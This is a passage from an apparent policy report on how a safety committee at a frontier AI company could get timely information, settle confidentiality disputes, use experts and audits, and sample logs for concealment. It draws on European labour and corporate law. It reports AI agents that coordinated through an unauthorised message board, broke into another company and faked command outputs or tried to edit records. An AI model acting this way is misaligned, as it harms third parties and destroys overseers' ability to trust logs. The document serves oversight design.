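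The event triggers look best in the table, but their figures are also the least realistic. The alert of 27 June concerned a port sweep (a scan for ways into other computers on a network), yet the on-call staff decided that the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. People who think a test can safely continue are unlikely to think the directors need to hear about it. The same goes for the team in May, if it saw the message board as just a curiosity.

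A trigger should therefore depend on facts that staff or software can observe without understanding them. OpenAI's plans partly meet this standard, since it is developing escalation rules for behaviours such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Copying the resulting reports to the committee would take almost no effort. But management will define the severity levels, so the committee should have a say in them. Timing matters too, because OpenAI expects its current monitoring to give a day or more of warning, which is far less than its staff actually had.

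Some factual triggers go off too often to be useful. OpenAI ran its hacking tests with certain safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. If the committee had been notified whenever a safeguard was off, it would have received a notice for every such test, even when nothing went wrong. A better trigger would be a departure from the test's approved settings.

The gate should cover any test or training run that resumes after a security incident, whatever stopped it. In July, a rule about restarting training would not have applied, because OpenAI resumed an evaluation. A rule about lifting a pause might not have applied either, because the server had failed and perhaps nobody had ordered a pause.

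The committee would also have needed more than a summary from the leaders handling the incident. Those leaders did not realize that agents had been communicating through the server, so they would probably have described an ordinary break-in. Management should therefore have to attach to its summary every earlier record about the same system, which here would have included the sighting in May and the alert in June. With those records, a director would have had five days to ask who had taken over the server.

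A test that starts without the required papers cannot simply be void, as a notice of dismissal can, because the computers are already running. The company's software could instead block a run until the register shows that the committee has had the papers for five days. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by type, and similar tools could probably enforce this rule.

### Early information and speed

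Employers object that early information is often wrong. If Renault had consulted its employees while it was still considering the Slovenian factory, workers there would have feared for jobs that they ended up keeping. At an AI company, an alarming test result may be traced to a software fault by the next morning.

This is a better argument against telling a whole workforce than against telling a small committee that can keep a secret. An early notice can also be limited to what somebody saw, when they saw it, what nobody has checked yet and when the next update will come, without a verdict. Even if all of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI reported to California had happened in one year, the committee would have received one or two short notices a week. The main danger is that directors will stop reading carefully after 30 false alarms, so minor events should go into a monthly list.

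The other objection is delay. The Commission's 2018 evaluation found that the EWC directive did not place an unreasonable burden on companies. But management often consulted EWCs late under those rules, so the finding is weak evidence about the burden of consulting them early.

A gate clearly slows testing. If a company restarts tests 20 times a year and waits five days each time, it loses 100 days of testing, although some of these would overlap. After the incident, OpenAI stopped all training of the model involved and, according to its blog post, delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Waiting five days in July would have been a small loss by comparison, but a gate also delays the many restarts that would have gone well.

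Drafters can reduce this burden by requiring a waiting period only for releases, large training runs and restarts after a security incident. The committee should be able to end the wait early, and its silence at the end of the period can count as consent, as it does when a German works council does not answer a notice of a planned hire. Management should never have to wait before it pauses a run, disconnects a server or repairs a flaw.

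An urgency exception for restarts would be riskier than the German one for transfers, because stopping a restarted test would not undo a break-in at another company.

The EU's flexible "reasonable time" standard suits a plant closure better than an AI test. The Brussels tribunal ruled five weeks after Renault's announcement, while the plant was still open. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after it found the compromised server, and no court or arbitrator could have decided in that time what was reasonable. A safety committee's charter should therefore state a number of days, which only the committee can shorten.

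## Handling secrecy

Even when a safety committee has a right to certain documents by a certain day, management may say that the contents are secret. Management can then withhold the information entirely, or it can impose confidentiality, which means sharing the information with the committee but forbidding members to pass it on. A committee cannot judge a model from an evaluation report with the scores blacked out, but it usually can if members are allowed to read the scores and only barred from publishing them.

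Confidentiality is harder for works councils than for safety committees because works council members report to the employees who elected them. A safety committee has no electorate, so it can accept much more confidentiality, and management has less reason to withhold information from it.

### What the law allows

Section 106(2) of the Works Constitution Act lets an employer withhold documents from the economic committee if sharing them would put trade or business secrets at risk. This is a little odd, because section 79 already obliges the committee's members to keep such secrets. The exception therefore protects the employer mainly against members who might break the law or talk carelessly. The works council's general right to information in section 80 has no such exception.

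The employer's view that a secret is at risk can be overruled. Section 109 sends disputes over missing information to the conciliation committee, and its wording does not exempt disputes about secrecy. The committee must act "without delay", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, but the Act gives no number of days. If the two sides cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair votes only if the first vote is tied and a second is held. Either side then has two weeks to challenge the ruling in court for exceeding the committee's powers.

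Section 79 requires confidentiality only if the information is a trade or business secret and the employer has expressly declared it confidential. Marking a document confidential therefore has no effect if it contains no such secret. The duty continues after a member leaves office. But works councillors may discuss the secret with each other, with the employee members of the supervisory board and in conciliation proceedings.

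Supervisory board members get fuller access to information in return for stricter confidentiality. Section 90 of the Stock Corporation Act, which lists the reports that management owes the board, has no exception for business secrets. Members must keep confidential reports and discussions secret, and section 79 of the Works Constitution Act does not allow them to share these with the works council. A safety committee made up of directors should get the same terms, since its members also owe the company confidentiality.

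The 2009 EU directive on European Works Councils (EWCs) let management withhold information if sharing it would seriously harm the company's functioning or "be prejudicial" to it. The 2025 revision allows withholding only for serious harm and requires management to give reasons. According to the preamble, these reasons must allow a court to check the refusal without revealing the secret. A member state can also require management to get permission from a court or authority before withholding anything.

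Member states don't have to permit withholding. The European Commission's *Final minutes 3rd meeting of Expert Group E03694* (2026) record that they may rely on confidentiality alone, and that several did so before the revision.

Under the revised directive, management needs a legitimate interest to impose confidentiality, and national law must define that interest by objective criteria. Management must give its reasons when it shares the information and, "where possible", state how long the restriction lasts. Representatives can challenge both confidentiality and the withholding of information in court, and proceedings must be short enough that representatives can still use their rights. It is too early to know how quickly courts will decide, because the directive sets no deadline in days and companies do not have to follow the new rules until 2029.

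### Four European Works Councils

*EWC Confidential* (Meylemans and De Spiegelaere, 2020), the most detailed study of secrecy in EWCs, found that management often imposed secrecy on information that was neither early nor sensitive. Meylemans and De Spiegelaere interviewed ten representatives and union coordinators from four councils: two (A and C) chosen for past disputes over confidentiality, one (D) for its good practice and one (B) for ease of access.

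They call confidentiality legitimate if management shares sensitive information in good time, and illegitimate if the information comes late or is not sensitive. Council B has a select committee, a small group that meets management between the full meetings, and its experience was so different that they assessed it separately.

| Council | When it heard | What members had to keep secret | How they responded |
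|---|---|---|---|
| A: chemicals, US parent | After the decision, just before management carried it out | Everything until the day after the meeting, then only some figures | Challenged management, once by walking out |
| B: chemicals, Belgian parent | After the decision, often while management was carrying it out | Everything, until recent meetings | Disputed the label and sought compromises |
| B's select committee | Early | Sensitive plans, even from the rest of the council | Mostly accepted it |
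| C: hotels and travel, US parent | Late, until recently | Everything, until the minutes came out about a month after the meeting | Negotiated over which pages were secret |
| D: chemicals, Belgian parent | In time to suggest changes | Mainly financial and production figures, and early news of mergers or job cuts | Accepted it |

Council B sometimes received slides with the word "confidential" at the bottom of every page. When members asked why, management said somebody had copied and pasted it. After repeated objections, management became more specific about what was confidential. Council C had negotiated limits on confidentiality in its founding agreement, but at the first meeting management handed out a package and marked all of it confidential on the cover page because some of it was.

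Council D received 150 pages on a planned reorganisation before a two-day meeting. It then had three months to prepare its response and could discuss the plans with local representatives.

Lawmakers allow confidentiality so that management can share sensitive plans early. In these cases, the councils told early mostly faced fewer restrictions than those told late. The exception was B's select committee, whose members kept quiet because they feared management would otherwise stop informing them. One member compared a secret to "a ball that you need to keep pushing under the water".

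Challenging the confidentiality label helped members speak more freely but did not clearly get them information earlier. Council A's walkout led, about ten meetings later, to a promise that documents would arrive at least 15 days in advance, but management still announced important decisions at the last moment. Council C's latest consultation was much better, but the company had also changed its managers, which may explain the improvement.

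Meylemans and De Spiegelaere then checked these patterns against the 2018 survey of EWC members, using 1,635 replies. About 39% of members said management often refused information on confidentiality grounds, and 34% often felt limited in what they could tell employees. Among those who reported refusals, 51% felt limited in this way, compared with 24% of those who did not. About 46% said representatives often challenged management over what was confidential.

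Members who described relations with management as hostile were much more likely to report refusals (72%) than those who strongly rejected that description (24%). It is unclear which came first, since refusals can also make relations hostile. But hostility cannot be the main explanation, because only about 7% of members described relations as hostile, and they make up roughly one in eight of those who reported refusals. Most refusals seem to happen in companies where people get on reasonably well.

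### Boards that mark everything confidential

Company boards also overuse the "confidential" label. Franca and Doherty, in *Careless whispers* (2020), studied 12 Slovenian companies, nearly all partly state-owned. In each they interviewed an executive or shareholder-side director, an employee member of the board and a works councillor. Eight companies marked all board papers confidential, three marked most and one marked some. Slovenian law does not define the term, which probably makes overuse easier. But Franca and Doherty also cite a wider study by Waddington and Conchon that found the same tendency in several European countries.

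The reasons for secrecy were often defensive. Four of the executives and directors thought it safest to label everything confidential, and five employee board members thought the people who wrote the papers wanted to protect themselves. Many employee representatives said companies were more open in good times, so a safety committee should expect more secrecy when a test has gone badly.

Some employee board members had an unofficial understanding with management that they could tell the works council certain things, but management could withdraw this permission if they said too much. Others passed on confidential information on their own judgement, sometimes under pressure from the council. Those who also sat on the works council reported the fewest problems, because they could raise the same subjects there. Almost half of the employee board members did not consult the council before board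 meetings.

If a company marks everything confidential, members can no longer use the label to tell which information is dangerous to disclose. They have to decide for themselves, and some will get it wrong.

### Leaks and stock exchange rules

Managers do have reason to worry about leaks. In a 2016 survey for the European Commission, cited by Meylemans and De Spiegelaere, 15% of employers but only 2% of employees strongly agreed that informing their EWC had led to breaches of confidentiality. The survey covered just 37 EWCs, so the 15% may be only a few managers. An earlier study found that breaches were rare. But employees have little reason to admit to leaks, and managers may not discover all of them.

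Half of the executives and directors in the Slovenian study recalled leaks to the media. They generally blamed shareholder representatives rather than employees. One had also seen an employee board member send text messages about a board discussion while it was still going on, and wondered how 15 works councillors would behave.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret. Suppose each person who learns it has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, for an EWC of 25 people, but only about 10% for a committee of five. If 200 engineers already know the secret, telling five directors adds very little risk. A reason to withhold something from a large council may therefore not apply to a small committee.

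*How to deal with confidential information* (2021), a trade union manual for European Works Council members, quotes British government guidance from 2005 that allows listed companies to give employee representatives price-sensitive information before announcing it to the market. Managers often say that stock exchange rules forbid this, but according to the guidance, neither the British listing and takeover rules nor the American rules do. The representatives must keep the information confidential and must not trade on it. The company may tell only a limited number of named people, so it could not inform the whole workforce.

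The manual is written for one side, and the guidance is old. But its argument is convincing for a committee of directors, who are insiders anyway. EU rules require companies to keep a list of everyone with access to inside information, and a company can add the committee's members to it.

### Which grounds hold against a safety committee

An AI company can have good reasons to keep safety information from the public. But management should be allowed to withhold it from the committee only if they can show what harm would follow if a few directors read it.

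The most obvious ground for secrecy is the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Directors need to know that an unrepaired flaw exists, what an attacker could reach through it and when the company expects to fix it. They rarely need the flaw's technical details, and they don't need copies of the weights or any passwords. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI told a supplier about the flaw in its server's software. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI cited secrecy to its committee, but after telling a supplier, it would have found it hard to justify keeping the flaw from its own directors.

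Dangerous knowledge is a stronger ground for secrecy. If a model has written usable instructions for making a pathogen, every extra reader adds some risk, and most directors would not understand the instructions. They can judge the model from the test method, the scores and an expert's conclusion. But at least one qualified person outside management should read the model's full answers, because management might otherwise describe a serious result as harmless.

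This kind of secret also lasts longer. News of a plant closure stops being sensitive once the company announces it, whereas instructions for a pathogen stay dangerous for years. Meylemans and De Spiegelaere's test therefore needs to change for AI, because dangerous knowledge is unsafe to pass on even when management's lateness is a good reason to distrust its claim of secrecy.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold information from the committee. Directors already owe the company confidentiality, which covers even a training method that could be very valuable to a rival. If that method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, the committee needs to know about it. If one member has ties to a competitor, the company should exclude that member from the agenda item and inform the others.

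Once the company's shares are listed, the fact that something is inside information is not a reason to withhold it from the committee. The committee will sometimes create inside information, since its decision to delay a major release could move the share price. Members should be on the insider list and barred from trading the shares.

Management may also cite a contract as a reason to withhold information, such as a confidentiality agreement with a large customer. According to the British guidance, no contract can limit a statutory right to information. A right that exists only in a company's charter has no such protection, so the charter should require the company to include an exception for the committee in every confidentiality agreement it signs. State secrets are harder to handle, because the law may forbid the company to share them with anyone who lacks a security clearance. If the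 company holds such secrets, at least one committee member should have a clearance.

### A rule for settling disputes

The rule below combines parts of section 109, the 2025 directive and the union manual. It is untested at an AI company, and the time limits are only suggestions. It starts with three levels of access:

| Level | Who can read it | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All members and the committee's staff | Evaluation reports, incident files, training decisions |
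| Restricted | All members, on a company computer and without copies | Unrepaired security flaws, valuable training methods, inside information |
| Sealed | One or two named members or an approved expert | Instructions for weapons, state secrets |

Documents should have the ordinary level of confidentiality unless a named manager gives a written reason for a higher one. An automatic footer would not count as a reason. All members should know when a sealed document exists, and those who read it should be free to tell the others how serious the problem is. Otherwise they would be in the position of council B's select committee, which knew about important plans but could not discuss them with its colleagues.

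The union manual advises representatives to ask why information is confidential, which parts are, until when, and from whom it must be kept. A written refusal to the committee should answer the same questions and also state what harm would follow if the committee read the document and who has already seen it. The last answer is easy to check and often revealing. For example, if the sales team has the evaluation results, management cannot plausibly call them too sensitive for the directors.

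Each refusal to share information should expire after 14 days unless management renews it with a fresh reason. A refusal that concerns a security flaw should end sooner if the company fixes the flaw. Confidentiality can last longer, but the committee should review each restriction at least once a year. It will usually keep restrictions on dangerous knowledge in place.

A neutral person should settle disputes. The company and the committee should choose this person in advance, because finding one during a crisis could take weeks. The Works Constitution Act similarly allows a standing conciliation committee. If the two sides cannot agree on someone, a court or an arbitration body could choose. The person must have enough technical knowledge to understand an evaluation and no financial ties to the company or its rivals. Few people meet both conditions, so the charter should also name a deputy.

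Management should send every refusal, with the full document, to the neutral person on the same day. The committee should not have to start the dispute, since members cannot easily argue about a document they haven't read. But when the dispute is about the level of access, the committee can decide whether to object, because it has seen the document or at least knows its conclusion.

The neutral person should rule within two days. If there is no ruling by then, the committee should receive the document at the restricted level, or at the sealed level if it contains dangerous knowledge or state secrets. The committee should never receive weights or passwords.

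Any waiting period before a restart or release should not begin while a dispute lasts, because the committee's papers are still incomplete. Under a five-day waiting period, OpenAI could have resumed its hacking tests on 12 July if the committee had received complete papers on 7 July. If OpenAI had withheld the incident file and the neutral person had ordered its release on 9 July, the tests could not have resumed until 14 July. This two-day delay would give management a modest but useful reason to withhold papers only when it has a good case.

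The neutral person is someone else who could leak, so the company may reasonably ask for background checks and secure equipment. Instead of refusing to share documents, management could mark most of them restricted, which would make the committee's work slow and tiring. A quarterly count of documents at each level would show this, and the neutral person could lower the level of a whole category at once. They could also rule on redactions in outside evaluators' reports.

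None of this works for a document the committee doesn't know exists. The register of evaluations and incidents should therefore list withheld documents too, each with a date, a neutral title and the name of the manager who refused to share it. If even a neutral title would reveal a secret, a number is enough for the committee to ask about the document.

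## Experts, inspection and audit

Even if a safety committee receives every document on time, its members still have to understand them and find out whether anything is missing. Works councils and supervisory boards can hire experts for this or inspect company records. AI companies have recently begun to admit outside evaluators, and some researchers want them to set up internal audit departments too.

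### Experts at the employer's expense

A German works council may consult an expert under section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act if it needs one to do its work properly, and the employer pays. But the two sides must first agree on the subject, the person and the fee. The employer can argue that the council doesn't need an expert, and the courts expect the council to try cheaper sources first, such as the company's own specialists. If the employer refuses, the council can go to the labour court, but by the time the court rules, a new system the council wanted advice on may already be running.

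Since a 2021 reform, the Act has treated an expert as necessary when a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the council no longer has to argue that it needs one. The employer can still object to the person or the fee, so the reform also lets the two sides agree on a permanent AI expert in advance. A safety committee with the same rule would never have to justify wanting an expert, since all its work concerns AI.

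French works councils have a stronger right to expert help. In companies with at least 50 employees, the council can appoint an accountant for the yearly consultation on the company's finances, and the employer pays the full cost. For an expert on new technology, the employer pays 80% and the council pays the rest from its own budget. Under the French Labour Code, the accountant may see the same documents as the company's statutory auditor, so management cannot prepare a smaller set for the council.

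In France, the expert has three days after being appointed to request further information, and the employer has five days to answer. Appointing an expert normally extends the consultation from one month to two. An employer that considers the work unnecessary or too expensive has to go to court to challenge it, whereas in Germany the council usually has to sue.

A safety committee's charter could combine these rules by giving the committee a yearly budget that it can spend without management's consent and giving its expert the same access as the company's own evaluation team. The budget matters at a company like OpenAI, whose committee apparently has no dedicated staff. Two months is too long for most AI decisions, so the committee should choose its experts and have them cleared for access before anything goes wrong.

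### Inspecting the records

An expert who works only from management's papers cannot tell whether they are complete. Section 111(2) of the German Stock Corporation Act therefore allows the supervisory board to inspect the company's books, records and assets. The board can assign the inspection to individual members or, for specific questions, to outside experts.

A single board member can demand a report from management, but only a majority of the board can order an inspection, so the shareholder side can block one that only the employee side wants. An inspection prompted by suspicion also signals distrust, which gives polite directors a reason to delay it. A safety committee could avoid both problems by letting any two members order an inspection and by scheduling a few routine ones each year.

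The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, showed how badly checks can fail when they rely on documents supplied by the people being checked. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in trustee accounts in the Philippines. The accounting firm EY had approved the company's accounts for years. According to the Financial Times, EY went three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

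Wirecard's supervisory board ordered a special audit from another firm, KPMG, in October 2019. KPMG reported the following April that it could not verify a large part of the company's revenue because it had not received the necessary records. Wirecard filed for insolvency two months later. A safety committee should treat a similar report from its expert as a serious finding and extend any waiting period before a release or restart until the records arrive.

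In response to the scandal, Germany gave audit committees at listed companies, banks and insurers a new right in 2021. Any member can now ask the committee's chair to put questions to the heads of the departments responsible for accounting, internal controls, risk management and internal audit. The chair must share the answers with all members, and the management board must be told about the enquiry without delay. Previously, directors who wanted to speak to a department head normally had to go through the management board.

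This right helps when senior managers know less than their staff. At OpenAI, the responders to the June alert knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who handled the server failure in July apparently did not. A committee member who could question only the head of security might have missed the message board, because that person may not have known about it either. The right should therefore include questioning whoever handled the event.

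### Why outsiders need help

American evidence suggests that a director's independence is of little use if the director cannot easily learn about the company. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, studied companies that had to add outsiders to their boards under new rules after the Enron scandal. Because these companies did not choose the change, comparing them with others gives better evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation would.

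The researchers estimated how hard a company was to understand by counting the financial analysts who followed it and measuring how much their forecasts differed and how wrong the forecasts were. Adding outsiders improved performance at companies that were easy to understand and worsened it at companies that were hard to understand.

A company that trains frontier models is probably close to the difficult end, at least on safety. The study measured profits and share values, so it isn't direct evidence about dangerous releases. It also doesn't prove that an outsider with a good expert would do as well as an outsider at a simpler company. But it is a reason to doubt that a company can fix its oversight just by appointing more independent directors.

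### An internal audit department

A company's internal audit department checks whether its risk management works, and reports directly to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) bases its case on the "three lines" model, which most listed companies use. The staff who make and sell the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line, and they advise and challenge the first. Internal auditors are the third line and take no part in the core business. A team that designs and runs a company's model evaluations cannot also be its internal audit department, because it would be checking its own work.

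Schuett argues that auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to contact. Studies of ordinary companies link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The safety committee could make capture harder by hiring the head of audit, setting that person's pay and approving any dismissal.

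*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices and divides the scope of audits into three levels. The example questions in the table come from the OpenAI incident.

| Level | What auditors check | Example question | How quickly the answer dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether evaluations and safeguards work as the company believes | Do the scores of a hacking test mean anything if agents can cheat? | Fast |
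| System | Whether monitoring, access controls and incident response work in practice | Does an alert about a port sweep stop the test? | More slowly |
| Governance | Whether the right people decide, with the right information | Who hears about a compromised server before tests resume? | Slowest |

Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive kind, so companies may be tempted to stop there. Gomez and colleagues warn against this, citing Equifax, an American credit bureau that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, and an auditor who read only the procedures could have passed it, even though it had not repaired security flaws it knew about.

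They prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Outsiders make the results more credible, while the company can reserve its most sensitive material for the internal auditor. Auditors from the safety teams need a cooling-off period before they check controls they helped to design. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo at first outsourced all of its internal audit, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

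In most industries, high-risk areas are audited about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model appears roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. They suggest checking governance annually and high-risk areas more often after an incident, though too many audits take staff away from safety work. For sudden problems, they propose rapid reviews of six to eight weeks.

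Even a rapid review would have been too slow at OpenAI. If auditors had started on the day of the alert, 27 June, they would have finished between 8 and 22 August, at least four weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. An earlier audit could have helped more, for instance by triggering a fake alert and checking whether it reached anyone with the power to stop the test. Outsiders have since run similar tests. The evaluation group METR lists two three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, in which researchers attacked the companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents. Both found new weaknesses.

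The last choice is what auditors can access. They may need organisation charts, policies and internal reports, but only interviews, incident records, evaluations, logs and code can show whether a policy works in practice. Gomez and colleagues suggest managing the security risk with levels of access, a closed room from which nothing can be taken, and limits on how long or how much an auditor can read.

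### Terms for outside evaluators

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. The terms of that work have varied widely, even within a few months at the same company.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. But OpenAI set the period to be examined as 7 to 13 July, and the agreement excluded its safeguards, the extent of the break-in, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not confirm its contents.

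METR's access to Anthropic has grown. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, intended to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand.

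The METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reported. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), they can use roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

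OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of the company's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception.

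| Evaluators and company | Time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Published August 2026 | Transcripts and some staff | Company set the period; safeguards and repairs excluded |
| METR at Anthropic, misalignment | Published October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Possible veto and redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, research speed | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, interviews | Company could refuse requests and redact anything not public |
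| METR's resident team at Anthropic | Announced October 2026 | Six people with internal tools | Redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Six people studying training, evaluations and internal deployment | Agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Internal alignment evaluations | Agreed scope |

OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limited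 its work, so readers should at least learn which questions it could not examine.

A fixed scope suits a study with a clear question but is a poor way to look for unknown problems, because management can only put a problem in scope if it knows roughly where to look. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A resident team that can follow up a casual remark from an engineer has a better chance of finding such problems.

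Evaluators still depend on the companies for access. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but the companies give it free use of their models. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process at any time without any announcement. A company's charter could make it harder to leave quietly by requiring evaluators to tell the safety committee when management ends their work, narrows it or refuses a request.

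More access also means more places where information can leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment reduces this risk.

### What Anthropic's August report left out

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Its August 2026 report estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to make each new model safe. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is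 a plausible cause.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version of the report that AI had made its research "significantly faster", though less than twice as fast. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

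Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

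A committee that had read only the public report would have believed that Anthropic was below its threshold, but would not have known by how much. "Significantly faster" but less than twice as fast could mean a speed-up of 1.3, at which a year's worth of progress takes about nine months, or 1.97, at which it takes about six months and the threshold is very close. A committee that had also read the private report would have known that management was unsure whether the company had crossed the threshold.

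Anthropic's directors may well have read the private version. The public version gave the company's best guess but left out the uncertainty around it. A charter should therefore require management to send the plausible range with each important estimate, along with its distance from the nearest threshold. It should also require management to explain any differences between the committee's version of a report and other versions.

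METR based its other report on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, though with much uncertainty, and did not try the unreleased models. Anthropic's lower public estimate could therefore still be closer to the truth for July. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

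Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

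The safety committee should receive every outside evaluator's report in full, on the day management receives it. Otherwise management could spend weeks negotiating redactions while the committee waits for the public version. The committee's copy doesn't need those redactions, because directors already owe the company confidentiality.

The committee should also ask what the evaluator's conclusion depends on. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several supporting arguments weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A committee deciding before the release would not have had that evidence.

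Evaluators can help overseers only if the overseers call on them. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed parts of it anyway. A charter could make such reviews automatic unless the overseers decide against one.

### Testing whether anything is missing

A committee can check for unreported items without reading everything the company produces. Suppose the company's computers automatically log every evaluation, alert and restart, and management cannot edit the log. The committee's register of what management has reported should contain the same items. An auditor picks log entries at random and looks for each in the register. Checking register entries against the log instead would show only that the reported items were real.

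If management has withheld a share *q* of the items, the chance that *n* random picks reveal at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the items are withheld, a random sample of 45 has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁵) of including at least one of them. At 20 minutes per item, the test takes 15 hours.

| Share withheld | Chance that 45 picks reveal a gap | Picks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
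| 1% | 36% | 230 |
| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 10% | 99% | 22 |
| 20% | More than 99.9% | 11 |

The formula treats the picks as independent. If the auditor never picks the same entry twice, the chance is slightly higher, about 91% for a log of 400 entries with 20 missing from the register. A gap could be the result of a software failure or an oversight rather than concealment, so the auditor should ask for the reason and draw another sample.

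If the register contains all 45 items, the committee can be fairly confident that management has withheld less than 5% of the log's entries. But a single missing entry may be the only one that matters, and a random sample of 45 from a log of 1,000 has only a 4.5% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check every entry of the most serious kinds and sample the rest. Suppose the 1,000 entries include 30 security alerts, and management has withheld three of them. A random sample of 45 has a 13% chance of catching any of the three, while checking all 30 alerts takes less work and catches every one.

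The test also depends on the auditor recognising a gap. A register entry such as "server maintenance" might seem to match a log entry about an intruder on the server. If the auditor notices only 70% of the gaps, the chance of finding at least one falls from 90% to 80%. Management must not be able to choose the sample. The company should also freeze a copy of the register before the draw, so that management cannot fill in gaps after learning what is in the sample.

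Management can defeat the test more easily by choosing the period it covers. Almost all of METR and Redwood's 1,300 transcripts came from a week that OpenAI had chosen, so even careful sampling could not have shown them how staff responded to the early signs in May and June. The log has to cover the whole period since the last test and every company in the group that runs models.

A log that nobody can falsify is also becoming harder to keep, because the AI agents may try to falsify it. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked. These were easy to spot. Agents also tried to edit the original records, though the investigators saw no attempt succeed. The log should therefore be on a system that the models under test cannot reach, and somebody outside the research teams should control it.

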